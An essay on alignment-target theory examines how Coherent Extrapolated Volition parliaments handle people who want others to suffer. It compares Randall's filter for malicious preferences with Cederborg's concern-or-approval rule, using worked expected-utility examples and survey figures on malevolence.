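A man who dislikes her garden only because it blocks his view is as happy with a low garden as with none, while a man who dislikes it only because she enjoys it minds a low garden as much as a tall one and doesn't object to tall trees that give her no pleasure.

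A man with both motives can reveal their relative strength through his choices between gambles. Let a be the value he puts on the view and h the value he puts on her not enjoying the garden. Suppose he is indifferent between a tall garden that blocks his view but that she doesn't enjoy, and a gamble with a quarter chance of no garden and a three-quarter chance of a tall garden that she enjoys. Then h = (a + h)/4, so a = 3h, and he values the view three times as much as her not enjoying the garden.

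His answers may still have an innocent explanation. If he prefers no garden to a low one, he may be allergic to pollen, or he may hope that she will get bored and sell him the house. Checking these explanations requires comparing further outcomes, such as a garden without pollen or a future in which she never sells. An AI with his complete utility function could make as many of these comparisons as needed, whereas observers see a person choose among only a few outcomes.

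Even then, her utility can't change while everything else stays the same. If she stops enjoying the garden, something in her mind has changed, and he may care about that too. He might think it sad that she has lost her love of flowers. The designers would have to decide which of these changes belong to her utility and which belong to "everything else". They could also let the AI examine his reasons directly, as in Yudkowsky's example from 2004.

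### Cases near the boundary

The same harmful act can have very different motives. The psychologists behind the Dark Factor, a general measure of malevolent personality, write in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that some people are aggressive because they lack impulse control, others use aggression to get what they want, and others enjoy violence, sometimes even when they lose something by it. Only enjoyment of violence suggests that a person puts negative weight on someone else's utility.

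Threats and rivalry need not involve a preference for another person's harm. A kidnapper who threatens to hurt a hostage unless somebody pays him would be just as happy to get the money without hurting anyone, so he places zero weight on the hostage's utility. Two passengers who both want the last cabin on a ship also place zero weight on each other's utility. Each hopes the other won't get it, but a second cabin would end the conflict. If one of them still minded the other having a cabin, rivalry would no longer explain his preference.

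In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg imagines Dave, who likes to crack his knuckles and wants to remain that kind of person. Everyone else wants the AI to make him stop liking it. This would lower Dave's utility, but the others would want the same change if he were delighted to make it, so their preference does not invert his utility. The AI has to judge Dave's loss by his present wishes, because the altered Dave would not miss his habit. If it used his later wishes, people could excuse almost any treatment by making its victims like it.

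Randall expected someone to object that Gregg might enjoy the sight of burning heretics for its beauty and not because they suffer. He replied that the AI could show Gregg an illusion, which would satisfy a truly aesthetic preference. But an art collector may want an original painting even if he couldn't tell it from a copy, and Gregg may want real fire. A better test is whether he would be equally pleased if the heretics burned but felt nothing. According to *What is malevolence?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, experiments suggest that sadistic people care whether somebody is actually suffering. If so, neither an illusion nor an anaesthetic would satisfy them.

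Envy can invert another person's utility over part of its range. Suppose Ben has a utility of 10 and Ann has 4, measured on a common scale. If Ann would rather they both had 4, she puts a negative weight on Ben's utility, at least while he is ahead of her, but she might not want him to fall to 3. Ann may instead care about Ben's status rather than his utility, in which case she might want him to have a smaller house even if he disliked the large one.

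A strict egalitarian who thinks inequality is bad in itself might also prefer 4 each to 10 and 4. She may feel no hostility towards Ben, but the formula gives her the same negative weight as the envious Ann. Lowering Ben's utility is one way to bring about equality, so the designers would have to decide whether her wish for his loss counts as a means to that end. If they decide that it does not, the definition covers a moral view that many people would not call malicious.

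Someone who wants criminals punished only to deter others would accept a fake punishment if it deterred people equally well, so he has no preference for suffering itself. Retributivists think it is good to make wrongdoers suffer even without benefits such as deterrence. They put a negative weight on a wrongdoer's utility while he is better off than he deserves. If he became worse off than he deserved, most would presumably want to relieve him, so the weight would become positive. A fanatic who wants heretics to suffer as much as possible puts a negative weight on their utility however badly off they are.

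The difference between retribution and utility inversion is clearer when a criminal sincerely wants to be punished and would be unhappier if he went free. Someone who wanted to minimize his utility would let him go, while a retributivist might still insist on punishing him. Bob's insistence that a powerful AI is unethical unless it punishes heretics may likewise be about what heretics deserve rather than how far they get what they want.

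Cederborg also describes George, who thinks it would be sort of nice if all heretics underwent a particular treatment. He might want this even if they came to enjoy it. In another version, he wants the AI to put heretics in whatever situation would make George himself feel the most regret. This wish doesn't refer to the heretics' feelings, but people are similar enough that the result would probably be terrible for most of them. George is therefore a spoilant in Yudkowsky's wider sense, although he has no utility-inverting preference.

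### Why extrapolation might remove malice

Some wishes to harm people depend on factual beliefs. A man who wants heretics to suffer only because he thinks God commands it would lose the wish if he learned that God does not. Randall's suggestion that heresy might lose its meaning is an argument of this kind. It has some support, since it is hard to think of many people who lost their religion but still want unbelievers to burn in hell. However, people who leave a religion often find new friends and adopt their attitudes. Someone who learned the same facts but kept the same friends might keep more of the old hostility.

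In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky gives an example in which the important discovery is about oneself. Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts other people and must be stopped. An AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he actually wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one.

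The AI predicts that Fred will eventually stop believing in celestial beings, but that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger. If Fred hated Steve less, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, and calls this a medium-distance extrapolation. He thinks that if people routinely modified their own minds, this conclusion would seem as obvious to us as that Fred wants the box with the diamond in it.

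Many malicious people may resemble Fred in disliking their own malice. *What is malevolence?* cites a 2023 study in which Sharpe and colleagues measured how much people like dark traits, such as callousness or sadism. People with high levels of these traits disliked them less than others did, but still rated them below the midpoint of the scale. This gives Yudkowsky's argument some support, although someone can dislike a trait in general without wanting to give up a particular hatred.

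Randall had a more general reason to expect agreement. He thought his moral differences from other people came largely from his experiences, including what he knew and how much he had reflected. He expected extrapolation to remove many of these differences, leaving mainly those caused by his genes and the order in which he had learned things. But people who become more alike could still agree on something cruel, and Randall did not claim that extrapolation would necessarily stop Bob from valuing the torture of heretics.

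### Why some malice might survive

A preference held for its own sake does not depend on a belief about what it will achieve. More knowledge can therefore show someone that their wish for punishment rests on a mistake, without necessarily changing a person who simply wants someone else to suffer. Cederborg relied on this when he argued that Bob could keep his objection even after learning that it conflicted with objective morality.

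Fully understanding what torture is like would probably remove the desire to inflict it in people who are cruel because they lack imagination. But *What is malevolence?* distinguishes understanding what somebody feels from sharing the feeling. A callous person can understand a victim's pain without sharing it, and a sadist might enjoy the pain more if he understood it better.

Learning where a desire comes from may not remove it. A man who learns that the desire for revenge evolved because it deterred attackers might see no point in revenge once nobody can attack him. But he would be unlikely to stop loving his children after learning that this love evolved because it helped spread his genes. Whether he gives up a desire after learning its origin seems to depend on whether he already wanted to keep it.

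Fred gives up his hatred because he never wanted to be a hateful person. But someone who is proud of his hatred could want it included in his volition. *What is malevolence?* reports that some research suggests certain people endorse their dark traits or don't want to change them. Its questions for further research include which malevolent desires would survive longer and deeper reflection.

Yudkowsky allows that some bad wishes might survive extrapolation. On Arbital he considers a hypothetical world where 90 per cent of people are "selfish bastards" at heart. In that world, any reasonable extrapolation would leave them willing to create artificial people and hurt them, as long as their own rights were safe. He does not estimate how likely this is, but he takes it seriously enough to propose a fallback procedure. These people might be indifferent to their victims' utility and find slaves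 useful, rather than want that utility to be low for its own sake.

Cederborg thinks it would be a mistake for designers worried about such results to choose an extrapolation method that makes people kinder. Using a special method for people like Bob would mean extrapolating different people by different rules, and changing the method for everyone could have unforeseen effects on people who were never dangerous. Bob might also be horrified by the person who was supposed to represent him. Randall accepted this possibility but said every version of CEV carries the same risk.

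If the order of learning matters, as he says, there may also be no single answer to what a person would want on reflection. A man might forgive his enemies if he heard one argument first, but not if he heard another first. The philosopher David Sobel has raised a similar objection, known as "too many voices", to ideal-adviser theories, which define what is good for a person by what a fully informed version of him would want. Sobel argues that a person may have many such versions who disagree.

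In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, crazy88 and a co-author suggest that CEV might escape such objections by using something like Bostrom's parliament for a single person, with several of that person's possible extrapolated selves bargaining over what the person wants. A commenter on the article adds that Yudkowsky had planned from the start to consider a spread of possible results, and that having more voices is a problem only if the computer can't model them all.

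This solution could bring back the original flaw inside one person's mind when the wishes are malicious. Suppose 99 of a man's 100 possible selves have forgiven an enemy and one wants him to suffer in hell. If the forgiving selves cared about the enemy's fate as much as Yudkowsky's ordinary people care about their own, they would make large concessions to the unforgiving self. Few people care that much about a former enemy, so the example exaggerates the danger. But bargaining could still give the unforgiving self much more influence over the man's delegate than averaging or counting the selves would.

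### How many people say they want to harm others

Cederborg writes that it is common to value hurting other people for its own sake. The largest public data set from the short Dark Factor questionnaire gives some idea of how many people express such wishes. More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries rated 16 statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). *What is malevolence?* reports the following percentages, which are not weighted to match each country's population.

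| Statement, paraphrased | Answer | Strongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would like some people to suffer, even if I had to join them in hell | Agree | 6.4% | 16.7% |
| I would accept one punch so that someone I dislike got two | Agree | 7.7% | 21.1% |
| I would be very uncomfortable hurting people | Disagree | 3.6% | 11.8% |
| I find it hard to watch someone suffer | Disagree | 3.8% | 11.4% |

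The first two statements come closest to a utility-inverting preference because respondents say they would accept a loss to hurt somebody. The other two measure callousness. People who feel no discomfort at another person's suffering may give her utility zero weight, and would then have no reason to cause the suffering unless they gained something from it.

Other surveys also find that a substantial minority of respondents report vengeful or malevolent attitudes. In 2021, about 12 per cent of respondents to the Socio-Economic Panel gave one of the top three answers on a seven-point scale to the statement "I take revenge if I suffer a serious wrong". On the Dark Factor website, where more than two million people have taken a version of the test, about 3 per cent averaged at least 4 out of 5. They chose to take the test, so they may differ from people in general.

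Some respondents may have answered insincerely or taken the mention of hell figuratively. If 4 per cent of the whole sample had agreed with the first statement without meaning it, nearly 13 per cent would still have meant it. *What is malevolence?* suggests that the true figures are higher, because people have more reason to hide such wishes than to invent them, and many also deceive themselves about their motives.

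The respondents' motives are harder to determine. Someone who wants "some people" to suffer may be thinking of a murderer, a former husband or everyone of another religion, and may want revenge, justice or the pleasure of watching. The Dark Factor researchers place the statement about hell under a trait that involves resentment and making excuses for immoral impulses, not under sadism. A person who would take a punch so that an enemy got two may simply want to win the fight. None of the statements includes the comparisons that separate hatred from the other motives in the garden example.

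The answers also describe people as they are now. Someone who agrees on a bad day may disagree a week later, long before extrapolation has given him new facts or arguments. Fred would probably have said in a survey that he wanted to stop Steve from hurting people. An AI would later have found both his hatred and his wish to be rid of it. A cruel person who believes he is just could give the same answer as Fred.

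If 16.7 per cent of eight billion people agreed with the first statement and, unrealistically, all of them wanted hell for everyone else, about 1.3 billion people would want it. If hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, extrapolation would have to change the wishes of about 94 per cent of them to bring their share of the population below the threshold in Yudkowsky's argument. If hell is a million times as bad, extrapolation would have to change the wishes of all but about 8,000 of them. A survey of people's present wishes could not show whether extrapolation would change that many.

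## The variant that removes utility-inverting preferences from the delegates

If extrapolation leaves some people wanting others to suffer, the AI could remove that wish before the bargaining starts. Martin Randall suggested this in 2025 in a comment under *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, after agreeing with Cederborg that people like Gregg and Jeff make Pareto improvements very unlikely. He described two options in a few sentences each, and neither is a worked-out design. The first removes utility-inverting preferences from the delegates. He proposed calling it Coherent Extrapolation of Equanimous Volition (CEEV), where "equanimous" means calm and even-tempered. The second leaves the delegates as they are and ignores such preferences only when the AI checks whether a proposal is a Pareto improvement. Cederborg raised all the objections to these options in the thread,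 which ends with his long reply.

### From a person to a delegate

Randall explains the equanimous variant with Dave, who cracks his knuckles. Other people may prefer that he stop, but they "can't prefer that Dave suffer". To produce delegates like this, the AI would have to do roughly the following:

1. Extrapolate each person.
2. Find the part of the extrapolated wishes that puts negative weight on somebody else's utility.
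3. Remove that part.
4. Build a delegate who represents what remains.
5. Let the delegates bargain and vote, presumably with a random dictator as the baseline.

Randall describes only the removal of utility-inverting preferences, and the other steps come from the parliament he was trying to fix. He doesn't define these preferences precisely, say what should replace them, or say whether proposals would still have to be Pareto improvements.

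The simplest replacement for a negative weight is zero. Write person i's utility as

uᵢ(x) = vᵢ(x) + Σ wᵢⱼ·uⱼ(x)

This extends the earlier formula by giving each other person j a separate weight, wᵢⱼ, while vᵢ still covers everything else. His delegate could use the filtered utility

ûᵢ(x) = vᵢ(x) + Σ max(wᵢⱼ, 0)·ûⱼ(x)

This variant keeps the positive weights, sets the negative ones to zero, and uses other people's filtered utilities in place of their original ones. To see why the filtered utilities are needed, suppose Carol loves Gregg and wants him to get whatever he wants, and Gregg wants Dave to suffer. Carol has nothing against Dave, so her own wishes contain no negative weight to remove. But if her delegate cared about Gregg's original utility, the delegate would ask for Dave's suffering on Gregg's behalf. The AI therefore has to filter everyone at once, so that Carol's delegate cares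 about what Gregg wants except for Dave's suffering.

A weight of zero can also leave a delegate with no reason to choose between outcomes that are very different for other people. In Randall's example of nine heretics, one fanatic and twenty cakes, the filtered fanatic would care only about his own cake. If he won the draw, he would take all twenty cakes and would be equally happy whether or not the AI tortured the heretics. Suppose the torture button can be pressed 1,000 times for each heretic, and the filtered fanatic tosses a coin to decide whether to use it. Without a deal, each heretic expects

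0.1 × 20 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = −48

That is better than the −98 she would expect from the original fanatic, but it is still terrible. The designers could fix this by making an indifferent delegate choose whatever the others prefer. The parliament would then give everyone two cakes, and each heretic would expect 2. This rule makes the fanatic's delegate slightly kinder than the fanatic, but it doesn't take away anything the fanatic wants.

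Filtering a person's wishes does not reduce his voting power. A man who cared about little except hurting heretics would still have one vote, and his delegate would use it for whatever minor wishes remained. The designers could take his vote away, but Randall does not suggest that.

### Before, during or after extrapolation

Randall writes of removing preferences "in the coherently extrapolated delegates", which suggests that the AI extrapolates first and filters afterwards. The AI could instead filter people's present wishes and then extrapolate the result, or filter repeatedly during extrapolation.

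Filtering before extrapolation would remove many wishes that extrapolation would have removed anyway, such as the desire for revenge on the Capulets in Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*. It could also miss malice that people hide from themselves. The campaigner against green shoes in the same article believes he is acting out of goodness, so an AI that relied on his account would keep his wish. To find his bitterness, it would have to examine his emotions more closely than he has, which is already part of extrapolation. Malice can also arise during extrapolation, after the filter has run. A woman with no enemies might learn who killed her brother and start to hate the killer.

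An AI that filtered continuously would remove her hatred as soon as it appeared. Removing it would also affect everything she thought afterwards, because someone who feels no anger about her brother's death may draw different conclusions from the same facts. The delegate would represent the reflections of a person who could never have existed. Cederborg's warning against choosing an extrapolation method to make people kinder applies most strongly to this version.

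Filtering last interferes least with a person's reasoning. By then Fred, who was ashamed of hating Steve, would have given up his hatred without the filter. The filter would have to remove malice only from people who still wanted to keep it after learning the facts, hearing the arguments and understanding themselves. It would have much less to remove, but the designers couldn't defend the removal as something those people would want on reflection.

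Filtering last can also miss preferences that began in malice. Suppose a man hates heretics, looks for reasons to justify his hatred, and concludes that any just ruler must punish them. He might later lose the hatred but keep the principle. A filter applied at the end would then detect no malice in him, although his delegate would still ask for the punishment. An earlier filter might have prevented him from reaching that conclusion, but using one would mean deciding for him which thoughts he could have.

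### Changing one weight or a whole moral view

Once Gregg's negative weight is set to zero, his delegate no longer gains from Dave's pain. The delegate may still consider heresy wicked, favour fellow believers and want the AI to enforce religious law. Gregg's delegate also has no concern for Dave, who must rely on his own delegate for protection.

Some moral views would change even under this limited filter. Suppose a retributivist thinks a criminal deserves a utility of 3. She is more satisfied as his utility rises from 0 to 3 and less satisfied as it rises further. A filter that removed only her preference against his utility rising above 3 would leave her objecting if it fell below 3, but indifferent if it reached 10. Her belief that wrongdoers should get what they deserve would become a belief that nobody should get less than they deserve.

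Bob, who objects to being ruled by an AI that fails to punish heretics, would need a much larger change. To make his delegate accept an AI that spares Dave, the designers would have to alter his views about the duties of powerful agents or about who may rule. A filter that only changes weights preserves more of Bob, including these views and his demand for punishment.

### The 1 per cent calculation with filtered delegates

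With Yudkowsky's numbers, an ordinary person expects −0.01 without a deal, because there is a 1 per cent chance that a hostile dictator will put her in hell. Suppose the filtered hostile people would merely take all the resources and leave everyone else with nothing, which is worth 0 to her. She would then expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

After filtering, the result no longer depends on how bad hell is, and it depends much less on how the parliament chooses a deal. Before filtering, an ordinary person could end up anywhere from −0.01 to 0.98, depending on that choice. If both sides now value resources in proportion to their share, ordinary people will accept no less than 99 per cent and the filtered hostile people no less than 1 per cent, so the only division acceptable to both is 99 to 1.

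The filter also preserves the animal activists' power, whereas changing the lottery's odds would largely destroy it. The activists want to end farming for the animals' sake, and would be glad if the farmers were happy doing something else. Their delegates therefore keep the wish to end farming, and a 5 per cent minority could still persuade the majority to give it up. If some activists also wanted farmers to suffer, their delegates would lose only that wish. No repair to the bargaining rule separates the activists from the fanatics by their motives.

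All this assumes that a filtered hostile person would leave others with nothing. He might have other aims that are just as harmful, like the man who wants exact re-enactments of a famine because he considers history sacred. Let q be the share of the hostile people whose favourite outcome remains as bad as hell after filtering, and let hell be k times as bad as heaven is good. An ordinary person then expects

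0.99 − 0.01qk

The table shows how far such remaining aims lower her expected value.

| Share of hostile people who still want an outcome as bad as hell | k = 100 | k = 10,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −0.01 | −99.01 |
| 10% | 0.89 | −9.01 | −999.01 |
| All | −0.01 | −99.01 | −9,999.01 |

If hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, a filter that misses one hostile person in ten still does a great deal of good. If hell is a million times as bad, the filter must miss fewer than about one in 10,000 to keep an ordinary person's expected utility above zero. The misses would probably not be random, because a filter that failed to recognise one kind of harmful motive would leave it in everybody who had it.

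The filter's benefit depends on how bad the remaining harmful aims are as well as how many remain. If all the hostile people kept a wish for something a tenth as bad as Yudkowsky's hell, an ordinary person's expected utility would be 0.89.

### What the filter would miss

Cederborg considers the equanimous variant different enough from the proposals he criticized earlier to need a new discussion. He does not count it as a Group AI, his term for any AI that can be described as doing what a group wants, so he accepts that many of his arguments against Group AIs probably don't apply to it. But he thinks the delegates of many fanatics would still want the AI to hurt heretics, and would still have a large advantage in the bargaining.

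Some people would want the AI to punish someone because they think an AI that didn't would be unethical. Bob's delegate, for example, wants the AI to do its duty, which in Bob's view includes punishing Dave. Whether the filter removes this wish depends on how "utility-inverting" is defined. If Bob cares only that the AI carries out a prescribed punishment, he might be satisfied even if Dave didn't mind it, so he has no preference about Dave's utility. If he thinks the punishment counts only when Dave suffers, he does want Dave's utility to be lower, but only as part of what makes an AI ethical. Randall's few sentences don't make clear whether this second kind of preference counts as utility-inverting. Cederborg assumes that it would survive the filter, which is reasonable if the filter removes only preferences for suffering itself.

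Others would want heretics to receive a specific treatment. George, for example, would choose for them whatever situation he himself would most regret being in. His wish doesn't refer to anyone else's utility, so the filter wouldn't remove it. A filter based on likely results could catch the danger, but it would then exclude preferences for their outcomes rather than their motive.

Cederborg adds that people like George don't need strong feelings to gain power, even though someone who barely cares about a treatment should give it up for little in return. Suppose 1 per cent of people are like George. They assign a value of 1 to owning everything while heretics undergo the treatment, 0.99 to owning everything without the treatment, and 0 to everyone else's heaven. Without a deal, they would still vote for the treatment, because it makes their favourite world slightly better. Everyone else therefore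 fears it as much as they would if George's group felt strongly about it.

Suppose also that each side values resources in proportion to its share, and that the parliament uses Nash's solution with equal weight for each person. Ordinary people would end up with about 0.98 of the resources if the treatment were 100 times as bad as heaven is good, 0.89 if it were 1,000 times as bad, and 0 if it were 10,000 times as bad. If the hostile people valued hell twice as much as owning everything, those shares would be 0.97, 0.88 and 0, so caring much less about the treatment hardly reduces their power. Cederborg's claim therefore holds up well under Nash's solution, but it still depends on how the parliament chooses among acceptable deals, because ordinary people could keep about 0.99 in all three cases if they made a final offer.

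Cederborg replied that Randall's idea of showing Gregg an illusion of burning heretics would not help with Bob or George, because they care about what actually happens, not what they believe is happening. The illusion would work for someone with a purely aesthetic preference, who only wants to see a spectacle, but Cederborg argued that this preference did not need to be filtered out. Even in the original parliament, it gives the person no advantage, because the AI can satisfy it without hurting anyone and nobody has to fear his vote.

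Cederborg's broadest objection is that the people whom a preference concerns still have no say in whether the AI adopts it. Steve, his example of an ordinary person, must trust the designers to have listed every kind of preference that could lead to him being hurt. Cederborg thinks nobody could complete such a list, because billions of people have formed their values in very different ways and some think in terms the designers have never considered. He also argues that failing to find a harmful example would not show that the design was safe, since the parliamentary version was popular for years before anyone noticed its flaw.

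This is a good reason not to trust a filter merely because it handles Gregg, Bob and George, but an incomplete filter could still be useful. Cederborg writes that removing a list of preference types makes no qualitative difference, but the calculation above shows that it can make a large quantitative one when k is about 100. His position is much stronger when k is a million, because even a few overlooked motives could then leave an ordinary person expecting something far worse than nothing. So how much the two men should disagree depends on how much worse than death an AI could make a person's life, and on how strongly people would fear it.

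### Ignoring malice only in the Pareto test

Randall's other option keeps the rule that a proposal must leave nobody worse off, but changes how the AI applies it. Nobody could reject a proposal because it makes Dave happier. People could still reject it because they dislike Dave cracking his knuckles. If s is the baseline outcome, the rule permits a proposal y only if

ûᵢ(y) ≥ ûᵢ(s) for every person i

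The delegates would then bargain over the permitted proposals using their original utilities, including any hatred.

In the cake example, the heretics do better under this variant than under the ordinary Pareto test. The fanatic can no longer veto an outcome because the heretics get cake, so a heretic who wins the draw can take all twenty cakes instead of having to give him ten. The fanatic can also take all twenty if he wins, but he still can't torture anyone. Each heretic expects two cakes. The fanatic expects a gain of 2 from his own chance of winning and a loss of 18 from the heretics' chances, because he hates every cake they get. An equal division gives him the same result, two cakes minus the heretics' eighteen, so everyone gets two cakes. Under the ordinary Pareto test, each heretic gets one and the fanatic gets eleven.

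By his own preferences, the fanatic is now 16 worse off than before the AI acted. Cederborg notes that this rule would allow actions that make things dramatically worse for some people, and he considers it very different in kind from Davidad's. Randall would presumably accept that result when the only loss is a fanatic's disappointment at other people's good fortune. But the rule no longer guarantees that each person will be left no worse off by their own preferences, which is what made Pareto improvements attractive.

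Cederborg thinks the rule would still permit nothing, because Bob and Dave would keep their opposing vetoes. Gregg might also insist on a particular treatment for Dave without referring to Dave's utility. The equanimous variant has the same gaps, but they matter more here because a single veto can block a proposal.

### Two temples and one set of stones

Cederborg then gives an example in which nobody wants to hurt anyone. Builders in ancient Egypt used the stones of a destroyed Middle Kingdom temple to build a New Kingdom temple, which was later destroyed too. Intef thinks anyone with enough power has a duty to rebuild the older temple from the stones. Ahmose thinks the same about the newer one. Each would consider an AI unethical if it didn't rebuild the temple he favors, and neither would accept being ruled by an unethical AI.

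The AI could easily satisfy either man, and most people wouldn't mind which temple it built. But it can't use the same stones for both. If Intef and Ahmose are as inflexible as Bob, the rule permits no action, even if the AI ignores every preference that refers to a human being.

The designers might respond by ignoring preferences about the AI as well. Cederborg imagines an AI, AI47, that ignores these, along with any that refer to people, are dangerous, come from hatred or spite, or make unreasonable demands. In its baseline, AI47 never acts, and somebody later builds a misaligned AI that kills everyone and destroys the stones. Intef and Ahmose would regard that destruction as an accident, like an earthquake. Each would prefer it to AI47 deliberately leaving the stones unused or building the wrong temple. AI47 can't arrange a genuine accident, so it still has no permitted action, and everybody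 dies.

A coin toss might help if people judged gambles in advance. Suppose each man values the right temple at 1, accidental destruction at 0 and the wrong temple at −c. A fair toss is worth (1 − c)/2 to each, so both would accept it if c were at most 1. With ten rival claims to the same stones, each person would have a one-in-ten chance of getting his temple and would accept the draw only if c were at most 1/9. A coin toss could settle some moderate disputes, but Intef and Ahmose might think it unethical to gamble with a sacred duty at all.

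The temple example is a strong objection to the filtered Pareto test because it shows that unanimity would be hard to reach even without hatred. No definition of malice, however good, would remove Intef's veto. A filter broad enough to remove it would have to ignore people's attachments to particular places and objects, which many people want a good future to respect.

The case of Intef and Ahmose is not an objection to filtering the delegates, as long as the parliament drops the Pareto test. Cederborg says the two men would gain no dangerous advantage in the bargaining, since hardly anyone dreads either temple. Their delegates could trade votes with others, and one of them would probably lose. He admits that he has not thought deeply about people like them.

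### What a broader filter would also remove

The designers could try to cover Bob and George by removing more kinds of preference, but each extension would also affect people who are not fanatics.

| What the broader filter removes | Whose wish it catches | What else it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Any wish that requires another person's utility to be lower, for whatever reason | Bob's, if punishment must make Dave suffer | A victim's wish for the just punishment of her attacker |
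| Any wish about what kind of AI is in charge | Bob's objection to an unethical AI | The wish for an AI that never lies to people |
| Any wish about how the AI treats someone who rejects that treatment | George's wish for a specific treatment | The wish that Dave stop cracking his knuckles |
| Any aim whose best outcome is terrible for others | All of these, and the historian's famine | Anything the designers wrongly judge to be terrible |

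Removing every wish that requires someone's utility to be lower would exclude far more than wishes to punish. If farmers want to keep farming animals, for example, the activists' success lowers the farmers' utility too. The designers could exempt wishes that harm somebody only as a side effect, but they would then have to decide whether Dave's suffering is a side effect of Bob's concern for an ethical AI.

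Ignoring wishes about the AI itself seems easier, because the designers would not have to examine motives. But people have good reasons to care who rules them, apart from what they receive. Someone may object to a deceptive AI even if its lies make her happy. If the delegates lacked wishes about the AI itself, they might agree to one that nobody would have accepted in real life.

A filter that blocks any treatment the affected person rejects would protect Dave from George. It would also prevent the others from asking the AI to stop Dave cracking his knuckles, a request Randall specifically wanted to allow. The filter is similar to the alternative in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, where Cederborg had already proposed giving each person influence over preferences that refer to her.

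Judging aims by their results would exclude harmful aims that contain no malice. It would require a standard for how bad an outcome may be for other people, and a way to apply that standard to outcomes the designers have never imagined. The designers would then mainly be restricting what the AI may do, and the motives behind a wish would hardly matter. This could protect people better than Randall's filter, but it would lose the main advantage of his idea, that the AI can leave people's other aims to the bargaining.

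If punishment has to hurt, a moderately broader filter therefore seems able to resolve the objection about Bob. It also seems able to resolve some versions of the objection about George. It can't resolve the objection that Steve has no say, because the designers would still decide which preferences about him count.

### The costs of getting it wrong

Even the narrow version of the filter requires the AI to work out why people want things. The man who wants his neighbour's garden gone may not know his own motive. Filtering after extrapolation makes this easier, since the AI would then have a detailed model of a person who understands himself. But it would have to examine his attitudes to everybody he might affect. Eight billion people form about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ pairs of one person and another whose utility the first might want to lower. The AI could treat many of these pairs together, for example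 by looking at a person's attitude to heretics in general. The bargaining would still be a huge task. Randall suspects that finding the outcome of a parliament is NP-hard, which roughly means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every large case.

Small error rates would affect many people. Suppose 1 per cent of eight billion people have a utility-inverting preference after extrapolation. Suppose the filter recognises 99 per cent of them and wrongly finds such a preference in 1 per cent of everyone else. It would correctly filter about 79 million people, wrongly filter another 79 million and miss 800,000. If hell were 100 times as bad as heaven is good, those 800,000 would lower an ordinary person's expected value by 0.01. If it were 10,000 times as bad, they would lower it by 1, which is slightly more than the 0.99 she would expect with a perfect filter.

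The designers could make the filter more sensitive, but it would then remove more innocent wishes. A mistake about the garden would deprive one man of his view, whereas a missed fanatic could threaten everyone, so it seems sensible to accept many more mistakes of the first kind. This has a limit, because if the filter wrongly treated the activists' anger at farmers as the reason they want to end farming, it would remove the protection the parliament was supposed to give animals.

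People who knew about the filter before the AI extrapolated them might also adapt to it. Someone who wanted to hurt heretics could train himself to regard their punishment as a duty, or to want a particular ritual that happened to be agonising. Extrapolation might expose the original motive, as it does for the campaigner against green shoes, or it might leave him with a sincere belief that the filter did not classify as malice.

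Even when the filter works perfectly, the delegate does not represent the whole person. After full reflection, a woman might want above all else for her brother's killer to suffer. Her filtered delegate would be indifferent to the killer's happiness, and might agree to give him a comfortable life in return for a slightly larger house for her. She would refuse that bargain no matter what she was offered. If she learned of the filter beforehand, she would have little reason to accept the delegate's decisions as her own, and one purpose of CEV was to give people like her no reason to fight over what the AI will do.

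## Giving each person a say over preferences about them

Two years before Randall suggested removing malicious preferences, Cederborg proposed a filter in which the AI would check whom a preference is about and whether that person accepts it. This filter wouldn't depend on recognising malice, so Steve would not have to trust the designers to list every motive that could lead to him being hurt.

### The concern-or-approval rule

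In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg modifies the parliament so that a preference about Steve counts only if it meets at least one of two conditions:

- It expresses concern for Steve's well-being.
- Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account.

The AI ignores all other preferences about Steve, and it applies the same rule to everyone whose wishes it consults. Cederborg calls the result MPCEV, a modified version of PCEV. He proposes "some version" of the rule and doesn't define "concern" or "approval", so the proposal covers many possible designs.

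As an illustration, let sⱼ be what happens to person j and r be the rest of the world. Suppose person i's utility divides neatly into separate parts:

uᵢ(x) = gᵢ(r) + Σ hᵢⱼ(sⱼ)

Here gᵢ covers i's wishes about the rest of the world, and hᵢⱼ covers his wishes about person j. Under the rule, his delegate would use

ûᵢ(x) = gᵢ(r) + Σ aᵢⱼ·hᵢⱼ(sⱼ)

The number aᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same person, if hᵢⱼ expresses concern for j, or if j approves of counting hᵢⱼ. Otherwise aᵢⱼ is 0.

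A fanatic's wish to punish heretics is about the heretics, expresses no concern for them, and would not get their approval. His delegate therefore no longer has this preference and votes for something else the fanatic wants, such as a larger temple. The heretics' delegates still believe in the lottery, but they have no reason to accept a lesser punishment because nobody will vote for the maximum one.

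Giving each person a say over preferences about them protects an ordinary person as well as a perfect version of Randall's filter would, if the hostile people in Yudkowsky's example want nothing else that is terrible for others. Both proposals also need a rule for delegates who have become indifferent to what happens to heretics.

The two filters differ when somebody wants to harm a person for reasons other than malice, or wants to change him without harming him.

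| Preference | Equanimous variant | Concern-or-approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gregg wants Dave to suffer | Removed | Ignored |
| Bob wants the AI to do its duty by punishing Dave | Probably kept | Ignored |
| George wants heretics to undergo a treatment they reject | Kept | Ignored |
| Everyone else wants Dave to stop cracking his knuckles | Kept | Ignored, unless it expresses concern for Dave |
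| A woman wants her brother's killer to suffer | Removed | Ignored, unless the killer approves |
| Intef wants the older temple rebuilt | Kept | Kept |

Cederborg's rule deals with Bob and George even if the AI never learns their motives. But the AI still has to examine some motives, because concern is a motive. For example, a man who wants his brother to lose weight may be worried about his brother's heart or embarrassed to be seen with him.

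The designers would also have to decide whether the present Steve or the extrapolated Steve gives approval. The extrapolated Steve, like the ideal adviser who recommends death, might approve of something that would horrify the present Steve. If the AI consulted only the extrapolated Steve, the protection would be only as reliable as the extrapolation. If it consulted the present Steve, he might refuse something harmless because he misunderstood it.

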